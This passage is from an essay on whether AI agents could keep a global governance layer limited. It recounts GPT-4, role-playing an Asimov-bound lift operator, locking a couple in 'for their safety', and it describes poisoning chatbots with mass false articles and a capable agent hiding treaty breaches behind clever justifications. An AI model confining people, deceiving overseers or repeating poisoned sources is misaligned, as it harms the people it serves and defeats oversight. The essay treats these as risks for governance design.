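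This could remove much of the need for central force to protect people's ability to leave. If every community that joined the layer agreed to use only AI agents that would refuse to confiscate a passport, track down someone who had left, or lock a gate, a ruler who wanted to trap people would need human guards. The layer would need few police of its own, so it would have fewer means of coercing communities over anything else. This is probably the best reason to think that AI could help keep the layer thin.

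Using AI to keep a global layer thin depends on the AI reliably doing what its designers intend. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that treaty-following AI assumes a system can really reflect on a legal question and decide it. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that today's agents are too unreliable for the job, and add that a very capable agent might justify a treaty breach so cleverly that no human lawyer could spot the flaw.

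Communities could also tamper with what the agents read. Under international law, anyone interpreting a treaty must consider how its members have applied it since. A community that wanted a weaker exit guarantee could publish thousands of false reports that other communities routinely stopped people from leaving. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to a pro-Russian network that was producing up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. Agents that consulted only an authenticated archive would be safer, although somebody would then control the archive.

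### What faithful interpretation leaves open

Even an honest interpreter has to choose when a clause has more than one reasonable meaning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens with 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule about recognising universal equality and fair treatment, the figure was over 85 per cent.

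The researchers then told the models how to read the rules, using methods adapted from the courts. One was to read a rule narrowly, by its words, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. These instructions generally reduced disagreement, though their effect depended on the rule. But the narrow and broad methods often gave opposite answers, so whoever chose the method would often decide the result. With no instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, which would be awkward in a model meant to keep a global layer thin.

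These models were fairly small, and current ones are much more capable. Greater ability should remove careless mistakes, but it cannot reveal a decision that the drafters of a vague rule never made.

He and colleagues also describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go down to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety because it had learned that the city was in lockdown over a deadly virus. It later let them out, reasoning that longer confinement might do more harm than good. The model had treated a rule to protect people as a reason to confine them, and a charter that told an AI both to keep people safe and to let them leave would contain the same conflict.

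A single AI judge would at least be consistent. Communities could test it on hypothetical cases before they joined, which nobody could do with the Supreme Court in 1788. Such a judge would probably have prevented some of the creep that came from new judges with new ideas.

Even an AI that applied the law faithfully would not have prevented all of the growth in federal power. Marshall's 1824 test left to the states only the commerce that did not affect other states, so federal power under it would still have grown as the economy became more connected. A global layer's power would expand in the same way if its charter let it act on whatever "affects" other communities, however loyal the AI.

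A charter that never drifts also keeps its founders' mistakes. Some northern officials refused to enforce the Fugitive Slave Clause, and some juries acquitted people who had rescued fugitives. An incorruptible AI enforcing the clause would have removed both checks. Founders who wrote a definition of "person" into a global charter this decade might make an equally serious mistake about digital minds, and they would have no way of knowing.

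AI could block quiet changes while leaving humans free to make open ones. It would enforce the amendment procedure, and the communities could correct a mistake by voting. This remedy works only if amendments can pass in practice. Under a strict AI guardian, American children might have kept working in the mills until eight more states ratified the child labour amendment. A layer that relied on AI to prevent creep would therefore need a much easier amendment rule than the American one, but an easier rule would also make it simpler to give the layer new powers openly.

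### The argument for the narrowest mandate

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay by the blogger unifixion, argues that some problems, such as nuclear weapons and dangerous AI, are so urgent that even people who dislike central power should accept a global agency to handle them. But the more urgent the problem, the more narrowly founders should define the agency's task, because every additional cause reduces trust in the agency and diverts its attention. For example, the essay argues that if activists used the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors to promote feminism in Iran, the result would be "not a feminist Iran but a nuclear Iran".

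This is a persuasive explanation of why governments agree to join. A government with unusual moral views has good reason to admit an inspector who only counts chips and refuse one who also reports on its marriage law. Task-specific bodies have also grown more slowly than general-purpose ones.

The essay is less convincing about what keeps a mandate narrow afterwards. It blames Franklin Roosevelt for trampling the Tenth Amendment under the pretext of the Depression. Roosevelt mattered, but the commerce power had begun to reach inside the states before he took office, and it reached segregation long after the Depression. The amendment was about as clear as a narrow mandate can be, but it was not self-enforcing. The essay also calls UniGov's task very narrow, although Alexander gave it five powers within a few paragraphs.

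Urgency can loosen the limits on a global layer's powers. The UN's scientific panel warned in July that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. If so, a safety agency must act on predictions. European judges found it almost impossible to contradict legislators who said that an obstacle to trade was "likely", and they would find it even harder to contradict an agency that said a catastrophe was likely. AI also affects far more of life than uranium, which few people handle. It is becoming part of schooling, medicine, work and worship.

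The essay proposes that anyone who wants a new global treaty on AI should show their sincerity by being willing to abolish an existing central agency, such as the one that runs American public pensions. Abolishing an agency might reduce the total amount of central government, but it would not help keep the new AI agency to its task.

Separate institutions would do more to keep the layer thin. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt dangerous AI development now, notes that nuclear control rests on several treaties concluded decades apart, with one founding the inspectorate and others limiting weapons. A global layer could likewise assign AI safety and the protection of exit to different bodies, so that the body able to shut down a data centre had no say over child custody and the body protecting exit could not switch off a community's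 computers.

Founders could also limit what inspectors learn, which is easier to check than what they intend. A human inspector cannot forget irrelevant things they see, but an AI inspector could examine a data centre, report only whether a forbidden training run was under way, and then be erased. The communities would have to examine its code together beforehand and agree that it could send nothing else. If it did send anything else, they would all know that it had exceeded its limits, but they would still have to be willing to act.
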